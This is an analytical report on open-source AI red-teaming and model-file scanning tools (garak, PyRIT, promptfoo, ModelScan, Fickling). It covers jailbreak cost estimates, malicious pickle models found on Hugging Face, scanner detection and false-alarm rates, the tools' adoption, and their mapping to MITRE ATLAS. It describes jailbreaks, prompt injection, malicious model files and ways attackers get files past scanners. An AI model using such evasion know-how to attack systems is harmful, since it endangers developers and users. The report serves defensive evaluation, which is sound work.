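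In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI tries to express this uncertainty as a cost. It estimates that breaking the weakest model cost $58, and that finding a break in the strongest ones, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI calls the second result "not a certificate of safety" because it covers only the attacks it ran. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

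The value of a clean result depends on how often the toolkit finds weaknesses that exist. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its assistant can leak another customer's data. If the toolkit finds such a weakness 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9 percent. If it finds the weakness only 30 percent of the time, the chance is still about 41 percent. No published test measures this detection rate for garak, PyRIT or promptfoo on a range of real applications. The bank could get a rough idea of the rate by deliberately weakening a copy of its assistant and checking whether the toolkit finds the flaw.

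### Repeating a test after a change

The *FAQ* for garak answers "No" to the question of whether the tool's results have scientific validity. It explains that users can't meaningfully compare scores from different probes.

garak can still combine a run's results into a single number from 1 to 5, in which the most important probes count double. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, no garak score is stable over time, and this is intentional. An unchanged target will probably score worse on a newer version of garak. Users should compare scores only if the version and configuration are the same, and garak produces a checksum that helps them verify this. The developers also warn that relying on the number instead of reading the full report is a security risk.

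Part of the instability comes from garak's comparative grades, which can change when its developers replace older models in the reference group with recent ones. If the new models are more resistant to attack, an unchanged target gets a worse grade. The developers acknowledge that frequent updates would make runs harder to compare.

When the bank checks a fix, it should therefore keep the prompts, toolkit version, settings and grading model the same. It can then run the newest version separately to look for weaknesses that the old prompts miss. The Cloud Security Alliance describes running PyRIT through pytest in this way whenever a model changes. It says PyRIT's stored conversations allow exact reproduction, but this can be true only of the messages PyRIT sends, not the target's replies.

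## What scans of public model hubs have found

Someone who scans a public hub doesn't know in advance which files are malicious, so a person must inspect the flagged files to find out how many are dangerous. Many published figures are only counts of flagged files.

### Scanning on Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site checks every file in a repository each time someone saves a change. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes an early version of the system, in which the antivirus program ClamAV checked for known malware and a separate scan listed the imports in each pickle file and highlighted suspicious ones. According to that page, the system is "not 100% foolproof" and users are responsible for deciding what is safe.

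Security companies have since added their own scanners. Protect AI (2024) brought Guardian, its commercial scanner, to the site in October 2024, and JFrog (2025) added its scanner in March 2025. Cisco updated ClamAV, which it maintains, to detect malicious code in common model formats. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, began supplying its results in October 2025. VirusTotal was also adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its own analysis, so these checks overlap, and a file that passes several scanners may have passed much the same test more than once.

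Hugging Face combines the scanners' verdicts into one label by taking the most severe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test of these labels with seven malicious and four harmless models, uploaded with the company's permission. Four of the malicious models were labeled "Unsafe", and one stayed in a queue without a final label. The other two were labeled "Safe" because they used Skops, a format that none of the scanners supported. Taking the most severe verdict helped catch one malicious model that only Guardian had flagged, but it also led to two harmless models being labeled "Unsafe" because they contained Lambda layers.

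A "Safe" label can thus mean that no scanner could interpret the file. Users may not realise this. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) compared five model hubs and found comprehensive automated scanning only on Hugging Face. It found no documented malware scanning on the other four (Alibaba's ModelScope, OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab), although OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution by hand.

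### Flagged models and malicious models

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) gives figures for Guardian's first six months on Hugging Face, up to 1 April 2025:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 4.47 million unique model versions in 1.41 million repositories |
| Flagged | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 models |
| Confirmed malicious | None given |

Guardian treats any code that could run as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The 51,700 models make up about 3.7 percent of the repositories, if each model has its own repository. Each has a feature that Guardian considers risky, but the figures don't show how many came from attackers.

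An earlier count has the same limitation. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, from early 2024, reported that ModelScan had found 3,354 models able to run code among more than 400,000. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of those 3,354 as unsafe, and Protect AI concluded that the site's checks could give a false sense of security. But most of the gap arose because ModelScan looked for more kinds of code, and many models contain code for innocent reasons. Protect AI did identify one clear danger, a model whose Lambda layer downloaded and ran a program. It needed its commercial scanner to see this, because ModelScan reports only that a Lambda layer is present.

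When JFrog joined the site, it examined the flags and judged that more than 96 percent of the models that pickle scanning had marked "Unsafe" were harmless. More than 28,000 others carried the milder label "Suspicious", including a legitimate model with three million downloads a month. JFrog was promoting a scanner designed to reduce false alarms, so it had an interest in a high figure. But the 21 "Unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected were all harmless, which is consistent with JFrog's figure. If 96 percent of flagged files are harmless, 21 in a row would be harmless about 42 percent of the time.

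JFrog also found malicious models that Hugging Face had missed. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the company, put the number at 25. JFrog describes one model that Hugging Face had labelled safe, although loading it would fetch a second, malicious model from another repository.

### Pickle in popular repositories

Pickle scanners are useful only if people still share pickle files. Qin and colleagues surveyed 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 (9.3 percent) of the repositories. The publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file has 7.2 million downloads a month. The 929 apparently include repositories that also offer a copy in a safer format, so the share offering only pickle files may be lower.

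Hugging Face's scan results for these files were:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

Nearly a third of the files were labelled "Caution", so a user who refused all of them would lose many popular models. Ignoring the label is also risky, because an unfamiliar import may be the only sign of an attack.

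Qin and colleagues also inspected the 685 files without a result and found nothing malicious. They don't report inspecting the files labelled "Safe" or "Caution", so the survey can't show how often those labels were wrong. It also covers only popular repositories, where malicious files may be less common than in obscure ones.

### The 41 malicious models

Ali and Case ran ModelShield, their runtime monitor, on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, and then tried four static scanners on those 41:

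| Scanner | Models caught | Share | Main reasons for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% | Gaps in the denylist; formats it couldn't read |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% | Gaps in the denylist; formats it couldn't read |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% | Containers it couldn't open |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% | Scans that never finished |

Fickling did much better on these 41 models than in the same researchers' benchmark, where it caught two of 84 malicious files. The file formats explain much of the difference. Fickling caught all 19 models that were plain pickle files, but only four of the nine PyTorch models.

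The models' names suggest that security researchers made most of them. At least 35 of the 41 have names that refer to a security test or an exploit, and 24 include the word "bypass". Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield detected them. Researchers have a financial reason to look for weaknesses in model files. Protect AI's bug bounty programme, huntr, has paid for reports of them since October 2024 and received more than 200 in the first six months.

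Eleven of the names mention ModelScan, and someone demonstrating a gap in ModelScan will naturally upload a file that it misses, so its 29 percent detection rate is a poor estimate of how often it catches ordinary malware. The rate does suggest that people who test their files against a free scanner can often get past it. Hugging Face's own scanning had flagged only six of the 41 models and part of a seventh.

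The same motive may explain why the other hubs had no malicious models, since a researcher who wants to show that a hub's scanner fails has little reason to upload a file to a hub without a scanner. At Hugging Face's rate, ModelScope would have had about 12 malicious models and Kaggle about four.

Ali and Case classify two of the 41 as real malware. One would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days. The other, which had no downloads, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged this model, but it was still online in September, as were 28 of the others. The word "test" appears in the account name of one and the repository name of the other, so even these may have been experiments.

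The team continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. It checked 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two that it also classifies as real malware. One of these stole login details and gave an attacker remote control. About one model in 2,100 was malicious, a similar rate to the one in 2,560 found in the first scan. *MalHug*, an earlier study that Ali and Case cite, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The two teams used different methods, so the higher rate in 2026 doesn't prove that attacks have become more common.

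### How many alerts are real

Because malicious models are so rare, even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms. Suppose PickleScan checks the 105,000 Hugging Face models, of which 41 are malicious. It catches 23 of them. In the PickleBall benchmark it flagged 16 of 252 harmless models, or 6.3 percent, and at that rate it would flag about 6,660 of the harmless models here. The share of alerts that are real is then:

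23 / (23 + 6,660) ≈ 1/290

If only the two models classified as real malware count, at most one alert in about 3,300 would be real.

ModelShield's count of 41 malicious models is a lower bound. Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. ModelShield had found only five of those eight. If it missed the same share throughout Hugging Face, the site's 105,000 models contained about 66 malicious ones. Assuming PickleScan still caught 56 percent of them, about one in 180 of its alerts would be correct. These estimates are very rough because the correction is based on only eight cases.

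The false-alarm rate has a larger effect on the result. The rate comes from a small set of pickle models, but most models on the hub probably contain no pickle for the scanner to flag. If 9.3 percent of the uploads contained pickle, as in the survey of popular repositories, PickleScan would raise about 620 false alarms, and one alert in 28 would be real.

People who inspected flagged models also found that most were harmless:

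| Basis | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| Worked example, false alarms on all models | 1 in 290 |
| Worked example, false alarms on pickle models only | 1 in 28 |
| Ali and Case, manual check of 565 flagged models | 1 in 71 |
| JFrog, review of models marked "Unsafe" | Fewer than 1 in 25 |
| Qin and colleagues, popular files marked "Unsafe" | 0 of 21 |

These figures come from different scanners and rely on different definitions, so they don't measure the same rate. But in each case, a company that blocked every flagged model would reject at least 20 harmless models for each malicious one. The company might accept this if its developers could easily find substitutes. A hub that deleted flagged models would remove the work of many legitimate publishers.

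### From malicious files to actual harm

None of these scans identifies a victim. Download counts are weak evidence of harm, because researchers and automated programs download models too. One malware sample from the later scan had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, which is surprisingly high for an unknown model. Some of those downloads may have come from software that collects or checks new files.

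Developers may also never see a warning on the website. Protect AI pointed out in 2024 that they often download models through code, where no warning appeared even if Hugging Face had flagged the file. In the month before its April 2025 report, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face for scan results. That figure measures how heavily Hugging Face used the service, but not how many users changed their minds about a model.

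Scans of public hubs also miss models that people share through private repositories, company systems or email. An attacker who targets one company could send a file directly to an employee without uploading it to a hub.

Harmful code on a public hub may be outside the model file. Siddiq and colleagues found about 45,000 repositories with Python scripts that run when a user loads the model and agrees to trust its code. Such a repository can be dangerous even if it stores its weights in a safe format. The team searched the scripts for known malware signatures and found matches in 7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories it examined, but 83 percent of those matches were for a 3D graphics file format and so are not evidence of malware.

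Some malicious models will evade every method used so far. ModelShield ran the models with artificial inputs, so it would miss code that runs only on a particular input. A static scanner may miss the same code if it can't read the file.

Deterrence is even harder to measure. A hub scan can't count attackers who gave up because they couldn't get a file past the free scanners, and it may miss the files of those who succeeded. A fall in the number of malicious models detected could mean that scanning discourages attackers, that they have become better at hiding, or that they have moved elsewhere. Comparing malicious uploads before and after a hub introduced scanning would help separate these explanations, provided researchers used the same independent detection method for both periods.

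## How widely the tools are used

An engineer can know about garak without installing it (awareness), try it once (trial) or run it before every release (routine use). A company can build a product that would stop working without it (dependence). Most public figures measure awareness, because GitHub, where developers publish the code of all five tools, shows popularity counts on every project's page.

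| Tool | GitHub stars | Earlier count | Forks | Contributors | Recent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| promptfoo | 26,800 (5 Nov 2026) | 8,269 (autumn 2025) | 2,800 | 322 | 0.122.2 |
| garak | 10,000 (16 Nov 2026) | 4,420 (May 2025) | 1,500 | 99 | 0.18.0 |
| PyRIT | 3,546 (April 2026) | 2,851 (Sept 2025) | 690 | 117 | 1.2.1 |
| ModelScan | 569 (Sept 2025) | 320 (Nov 2024) | 71 (Nov 2024) | 20 (Nov 2024) | 0.8.8 |
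| Fickling | Not available | Not available | Not available | Not available | 0.1.11 |

The November figures come from *promptfoo/promptfoo* (2026) and *NVIDIA/garak* (2026), two pages on Trendshift, a site that tracks GitHub projects. PT-Edge (2026), another tracker, counted PyRIT's stars and forks, and AppSec Santa counted its contributors. The earlier figures for promptfoo, garak and PyRIT are from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For Protect AI's ModelScan, the earlier count is from Snyk, which checks open-source packages for security problems, and the later count is from SourcePulse. Snyk also rated the scanner's popularity as "Small".

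Promptfoo has far more GitHub stars than garak, which has far more than PyRIT, and ModelScan is well behind all three. The counts were taken on dates that differ by more than a year, so only the large gaps mean much.

### What a star measures

A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add to a project with one click. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. Developers still consult star counts when choosing software, and some investors consult them when judging whether a start-up's product is viable.

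This gives projects a reason to buy stars, which merchants usually sell in batches of 50 or 100. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of bought stars. One was an account that starred a single project and then went quiet. The other was a group of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short period, as a merchant's accounts would when filling orders. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, a little under 2 percent of all stars in the data, and 18,617 projects with apparent campaigns. When they tested the method on a malware campaign others had already confirmed, it caught 81 percent of the projects and 76 percent of the accounts.

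Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived projects that spread malware. AI and language-model projects were among those that received the most of the rest. Buying stars attracted real attention for less than two months and did a project more harm than good after that. A few fake stars on a popular project don't prove that its owner bought them, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look like ordinary users.

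Promptfoo's recent growth looks ordinary. Between 6 September and 5 November 2026, it gained 11 to 62 stars a day, averaging about 36 on weekdays and 24 at weekends. This pattern is consistent with people coming across the tool at work, since a batch of bought stars would tend to show up as a spike.

The earlier growth was faster but is harder to interpret. Promptfoo gained roughly 1,600 stars a month between autumn 2025 and August 2026, compared with about 1,000 a month in autumn 2026. News of its sale to OpenAI probably explains some of the difference. According to Star History's *promptfoo/promptfoo* (2026), the project reached first place on a GitHub trending list on 10 March, the day after OpenAI announced the deal. Some people who starred it that week may have read about the sale without ever running the software.

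Outsiders also now have a harder time checking who starred a project. GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) says that only a project's administrators and collaborators can now see the list of accounts that starred it. Other people can still get the star totals by date.

Promptfoo is also hard to compare with the security-only toolkits because developers use it for ordinary quality testing too. Its GitHub page lists automated evaluation of prompts and models first among its uses, ahead of red teaming. A developer may use it only to check whether a cheaper model answers customers' questions as well as an expensive one. DeepEval, a general framework for evaluating language models, has 19,300 stars by Trendshift's count. That is almost twice as many as garak, so quality testing seems to attract a larger audience than security testing. Promptfoo's lead over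 garak may reflect this larger audience more than any preference among security testers.

### Forks and contributors

A fork is a user's own copy of a project's code on GitHub. People usually fork a project to change it or prepare a contribution, so forking takes slightly more commitment than adding a star. But many forks are never changed, and people can run garak without forking it.

Counts of garak's contributors depend on the method. Trendshift counted 99 in mid-November 2026. HelloGitHub, which recommends open-source projects, counted 165 when garak had about 300 more stars, which it gains in only a few weeks at its current rate. One site probably includes people the other leaves out, such as contributors without a linked GitHub account, because garak could not have gained 66 contributors in that time at its usual pace. Its developers accepted only 45 sets of changes in the two months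 to mid-November.

Promptfoo's developers accepted 985 sets of changes in a similar period. This is a sign of very active development, but a company's own staff can produce that much activity even if the number of users is not growing.

Version numbers are an even weaker guide to how widely a tool is used, because each project sets its own numbering and a recent release shows only that someone maintains the tool. The version numbers in the table for garak, PyRIT and ModelScan come from the download pages of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Protect AI.

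### Downloads

ModelScan, Fickling, garak and PyRIT are Python packages that most users install from PyPI, the public registry. Promptfoo's main channel is npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript. Users can also install promptfoo through PyPI or Homebrew, or run it with a command that needs no installation, so no single registry covers all of its users.

PyPI doesn't display download counts on its project pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls such counts "highly inaccurate" and explains why they can be too low or too high. Python's installer keeps copies of packages it has downloaded, so a user who reinstalls one may not add to the count. Mirrors, which are copies of the whole registry, can raise or lower the count, and some people run scripts to inflate it.

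Automated systems are a larger problem for counting users. If the bank's build system installs garak afresh for each of 50 code changes every working day, it would add more than 1,000 downloads a month, although only a few engineers might read the results. A second bank could give garak to 200 engineers through an internal mirror and add one download.

Download counts can differ greatly from the number of users, as they do for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. Estève's *PyPI in the face* reports about 100 million downloads a month and 1.2 million visitors to the library's website. More than half of the downloads came from Amazon's version of Linux, which suggests automated jobs in Amazon's cloud. The most downloaded release in 2025 dated from Christmas 2021. Only 10 to 15 percent of the downloads carried the label that automated build systems are supposed to add, so filtering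 by that label would not remove most of the automated traffic.

Growth figures can also mislead, particularly for small packages. Estève breaks down monthly downloads of skore, a new companion to scikit-learn, by the program that fetched them. Between March and June 2025, total downloads rose by about two thirds, from 2,200 to 3,700, while downloads by pip and uv, the installers people normally use, quadrupled from 640 to 2,600. Most of the March downloads came from mirrors and other software. A small package such as ModelScan could show slow or rapid growth over the same months depending on which downloads the analyst counted.

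Several sites summarize the underlying download data under different rules. PyPI Stats leaves out known mirrors and keeps only 180 days of records, too few to show whether use of garak has grown since 2024. Estève considers it misleading to compare packages by their downloads, which a ranking of these tools would require.

Trackers also contain errors. In April 2026, PT-Edge listed no package and zero monthly downloads for PyRIT, although Microsoft distributes the toolkit through PyPI.

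### Dependent projects

A count of dependent projects should be better evidence of serious use, because it includes only software whose developers have declared that they need the tool. The count works well for a library that other programs call, but poorly for command-line programs such as garak and ModelScan, which a company can run every night without mentioning them in any public code.

The count also misses private software. For example, a search of public packages would not find Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT. PT-Edge listed no dependents for PyRIT, but it had also failed to find the package.

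### Promptfoo's user figures

When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, different accounts of the deal gave very different numbers of users. The figures come from two dates and count different things:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 developers | July 2025 | Developers using the free framework |
| More than 30 Fortune 500 companies | July 2025 | Companies running the paid platform in production |
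| More than 350,000 developers | March 2026 | Developers who have ever used the tool |
| 130,000 developers | March 2026 | Developers active each month |
| More than 25 percent of the Fortune 500 | March 2026 | Companies with teams that rely on the tool |

The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* traces the first two figures to Promptfoo's funding round in July 2025, but the site's article on the sale presents them near the top as current user numbers. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, gave the other three when they announced the sale.

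The two totals for developers can both be correct. A count of everyone who has ever used a tool can only rise, and it includes people who tried promptfoo once in 2023. The figure of 130,000 monthly users is a closer measure of routine use, but the founders don't explain how they identify a developer or what counts as activity. If they counted machines, a developer with a laptop and an office computer would be counted twice, and an automated build that starts on a new machine each time could be counted as a new user on every run.

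The figures for large companies are harder to reconcile. A quarter of the Fortune 500 is at least 125 companies, four times as many as eight months earlier. Promptfoo may have grown that fast, but the definition also changed. The July figure covered companies that ran the paid platform on working products, while the March figure covered companies with teams that "rely on" the tool. Under the March definition, a company with 100,000 employees could qualify if one team used the free version.

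OpenAI's announcement makes the definition even less clear. It describes a suite of tools "trusted by over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies" and separately says that the open-source library is widely used. A reader could reasonably conclude that more than 125 large companies were paying customers, which the founders did not claim. Neither announcement gives the number of paying customers.

Other claims are weaker evidence of how widely the tools are used. According to promptfoo's GitHub page, the tool powers applications that serve more than ten million people. That figure counts people who use the applications rather than promptfoo itself, and one large application could account for all of them. Webster wrote the first version while leading a team at the chat service Discord, which shipped AI products to 200 million users. The GitHub page also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users, and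 The Next Web found Anthropic and Google named on the company's website. None of this shows whether a whole safety team runs promptfoo before each model release or a few engineers use it to compare prompts.

All these figures come from promptfoo when it was raising money or selling itself, and none separates security testing from quality testing. Even so, they probably indicate large-scale use. If only a tenth of its monthly users ran a red-team test, promptfoo would have 13,000 active security testers. No other maker among the five has published a comparable figure.

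### Who is known to use them

Dheekonda and colleagues name Garak, PyRIT, promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval as the most widely adopted frameworks for automated red teaming. They give no figures, but they work for a competitor, Dreadnode, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

Ecosyste.ms found garak on 33 curated lists of recommended software. Many list-makers seem to copy short descriptions instead of testing the tools. One list wrongly puts garak among AI products that generate user interfaces. Two social-media posts in different languages, from October and November 2026, start their lists of AI security tools with garak, PyRIT and promptfoo in the same order. These lists help new users find the tools, but being on one is evidence only that people have heard of a tool.

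Outside researchers provide the clearest evidence of trials. Fujitsu's researchers compared garak and PyRIT in 2024, and the academic teams that tested new pickle scanners all ran ModelScan for comparison. McRee tried ModelScan for the SANS Internet Storm Center in February 2025, soon after news reports of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face. Some researchers also use the tools in their own research. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists garak 0.13.0 among the software used to build and test an attacking model. Such use is easy to document because researchers name their software in papers, while companies rarely have a reason to name theirs.

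PyRIT has the best-documented routine use, mostly inside Microsoft. Tori Westerhoff, who leads operations for Microsoft's AI Red Team, and Roman Lutz, who builds its tools, describe their work in the Talk Python podcast interview *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Westerhoff's group tests high-risk AI models, systems and features across the company, and Lutz works on removing the tedious parts of that job, largely through PyRIT. Microsoft has also described specific exercises in which its staff used the toolkit. These accounts show that professionals find PyRIT useful in a company whose engineers can change it whenever they need to, but they are weaker evidence of its usefulness to an organization such as a bank, which would have to learn it from the documentation.

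There is less independent evidence of routine use. One post that Trendshift links to promptfoo comes from Outrun, a service that says it audits every model it offers every three days with open-source tools and publishes all the results. The post describes a regular process, but it is Outrun's own marketing and doesn't specify which tests promptfoo performs.

Most of the named products that depend on these tools come from the tools' own makers. Microsoft built RAMPART on PyRIT, Protect AI built its paid scanner Guardian on ModelScan, and OpenAI planned to build promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Derczynski and colleagues say that companies have built successful products on garak, but they don't name the companies, so readers can't check the claim. The two outside examples both involve scanners. VirusTotal was adding ModelScan to its file analysis in late 2025,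 and DefectDojo can import Fickling's findings.

Popularity counts are especially misleading for scanners because one platform can scan files for millions of people, as Hugging Face does with PickleScan. ModelScan's 569 stars show that few developers follow the project, but they are a poor measure of how many files it checks.

The evidence is only enough to rank the tools by how well known they are, with promptfoo first, followed by garak, PyRIT and ModelScan. Promptfoo has probably also been tried by the most people, judging by the large figures its maker reports, though an unknown share of them never used it for security. Routine use is better documented for PyRIT than for garak, but this may only mean that Microsoft writes more about its own work. There are no comparable figures for Fickling, and its users would be hard to count anyway because a developer can build it into a program that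 loads models and never run it as a separate tool.

Researchers could settle much of the question of how widely these tools are used by surveying security teams about which ones they ran in the past month, and on what, instead of which ones they have heard of. It would also help if AI developers used their safety reports to name the toolkit, its version and the attacks they ran with it. A job advertisement that lists experience with garak is weaker evidence, because employers often list tools they hope to adopt.

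### Use by attackers

There is no known documented case of a criminal using any of the five tools in an attack. Attackers could use them, because the tools are free and the attack toolkits contain ready-made prompts. Trendshift links garak to a Chinese-language post from October 2026 whose author writes that open-source projects have cut the time an attack takes from months to days. The post lists software that might help an attacker but doesn't describe an actual attack.

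The lack of cases is only weak evidence that attackers avoid the tools, because a company that receives a hostile prompt usually can't tell what software sent it. Even if the prompt matches one of garak's published attacks word for word, the sender may have used garak or copied the text from elsewhere, and could be a researcher or the company's own tester. PyRIT's adaptive attacks are even harder to recognise, because they have no published text to match.

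Scanners leave even less trace. An attacker can run ModelScan on their own machine to check whether a malicious file passes, and send nothing to the victim until the file is ready. The closest evidence of this use is a group of malicious models on Hugging Face with "ModelScan" in their names, but security researchers probably made most of them.

Criminals can also exploit the popularity of security tools by publishing malicious programs under trusted names. Hao He and colleagues describe a GitHub project that looked like a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. It had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. A false copy of garak or ModelScan could collect fake stars in the same way, so a link from the maker's own website is a safer guide to the genuine project than the number of stars.

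## What the tools contribute to MITRE ATLAS and other taxonomies

A free tool can help people who never run it if it adds to the public catalogues that defenders use for planning. The best-known catalogue for AI is MITRE ATLAS. A tool's developers can label its tests with ATLAS terms, but this doesn't add to the catalogue. A vendor's researchers can add to it by submitting a new technique or case study, which may be unrelated to the vendor's free tool. Users can also turn a tool's output into a record in a shared database, though the main example involves a database other than ATLAS.

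### How ATLAS works

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a *tactic*, an attacker's goal, such as stealing data (Exfiltration). The column lists *techniques*, methods of reaching that goal, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques. A *mitigation* is a defence against one or more techniques. A *case study* describes one attack step by step and names the technique used in each step.

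In release 2026.07 of ATLAS, MITRE (2026) lists malicious code in a pickle file under Embed Malware, and a victim loading such a file under Unsafe AI Artifacts. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, lists vulnerability scanning as one mitigation for unsafe artifacts. Scanners such as ModelScan and Fickling therefore fit into ATLAS as a defence, while the attack toolkits carry out some of its techniques.

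Techniques also have a maturity label, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATLAS labels Embed Malware as Realized, but Poison AI Model, which covers tampering with a model's weights, as only Demonstrated. The labels describe the evidence that a technique works, not how often attackers use it.

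ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since 2025:

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's 2021 launch notes and the second from its 2025 update. The third comes from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, except for the number of mitigations, which comes from EC-Council, a training company that reports the same number of case studies. Fourteen of the current tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are unique to ATLAS.

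The July release of ATLAS added at least one sub-technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which covers tampering with the chat templates in GGUF files. Promptfoo's ModelAudit also inspects these templates. The sub-technique is broader than a check for executable code because it includes templates that secretly give the model instructions. Researchers had been discussing template attacks for some time, so the overlap doesn't show that ModelAudit influenced ATLAS.

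### How an entry gets in

MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. A contributor can write a case study as a structured file and upload it to the ATLAS website, which then checks the file against a schema, according to a copy of MITRE's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. This check can catch a badly formed entry, but it doesn't verify that the attack happened as described. MITRE makes that judgement and decides what to publish.

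Trend Micro, a security company, counted only 31 case studies accepted by ATLAS between 2020 and its own submission in 2025. The pace has since increased, with 24 case studies added in the eight months after September 2025, compared with 20 in the previous four years. A new submission process and a move to monthly releases probably explain part of the increase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes both changes. CTID is the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre whose member companies help expand the catalogue.

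### Promptfoo's ATLAS preset

Promptfoo's toolkit includes a preset that selects tests by ATLAS tactic. A user can run tests for the whole matrix with one line in the configuration file, or name individual tactics. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* lists tests for 15 of the 16 tactics and marks AI Model Access as a gap.

Promptfoo doesn't cover AI Model Access, which in ATLAS means the ways an attacker gets to use or inspect a model, from sending it requests through a product to obtaining full knowledge of its internals. A promptfoo user has already connected the toolkit to the target, so its prompts can't test how an outsider would gain that access.

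Promptfoo's choice of tests for the Resource Development tactic is harder to justify. The three tests check whether the target will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or indiscriminate weapons. MITRE defines the tactic as an attacker's effort to establish resources that can support an operation, including accounts, infrastructure, AI artifacts and attack software. The attacker usually does this before interacting with the target.

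If the bank's assistant tells a customer how to make an illegal drug, the bank has a safety problem, but the answer doesn't help the customer attack an AI system. If the assistant refuses, the bank still doesn't know whether an attacker could open false accounts or prepare a poisoned document for the assistant to retrieve.

The cybercrime test fits Resource Development better than the drug test does. One ATLAS sub-technique under that tactic covers attackers who obtain generative AI to help with an operation, and according to its entry, they may need to jailbreak the model first. An assistant that writes malware could be such a resource. Drug advice would fit more naturally under Impact, which covers harm to a system or to confidence in it. Promptfoo already puts its general collection of harmful-content tests there, so the drug test may count towards both tactics.

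Some of the other mappings are loose but defensible. MITRE files LLM Prompt Injection under Execution, while Promptfoo lists its indirect injection test under Initial Access, AI Attack Staging and Exfiltration. An injected instruction can serve any of those goals, and MITRE also assigns some techniques to several tactics. But Promptfoo's test provides only one set of results for all three tactics.

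Counting tactics also doesn't show how much of each tactic the tests examine. Promptfoo counts a tactic as mapped if it has any relevant tests, even if they cover only one of its techniques. The company names six of the catalogue's roughly 101 techniques as examples of what its plugins test. Neither that list nor the count of 15 out of 16 tactics measures its full coverage. One of the six is training-data poisoning, which happens before the application answers any prompts. A test might reveal the effects of poisoned data, but only if it happened to trigger them.

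Promptfoo acknowledges the missing tactic in its coverage table but writes further down that the preset "tests your AI system against all MITRE ATLAS tactics", so a hurried reader could easily conclude that it covers them all. The reasoning that makes AI Model Access a gap also makes most of Resource Development one, because prompts to the target can't detect preparations an attacker makes elsewhere.

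### What garak and PyRIT label

Garak mostly labels its probes with categories from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of AI failures. The developers store these labels in each probe's tags field. One probe checks whether a model will reproduce the signature of EICAR, a harmless file used to test antivirus software. Derczynski and colleagues tag it as both Information Leak and Adversarial Example. Another probe checks for bullying and has one tag for AVID's toxicity category and one from Risk Cards, a separate scheme for describing harms from language models.

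The tags on garak's probes use a format from MISP, a platform for sharing threat information. The format can hold categories from any taxonomy written for it, so garak's developers could add ATLAS labels without changing how the probes work. None of the tags in the published examples comes from ATLAS.

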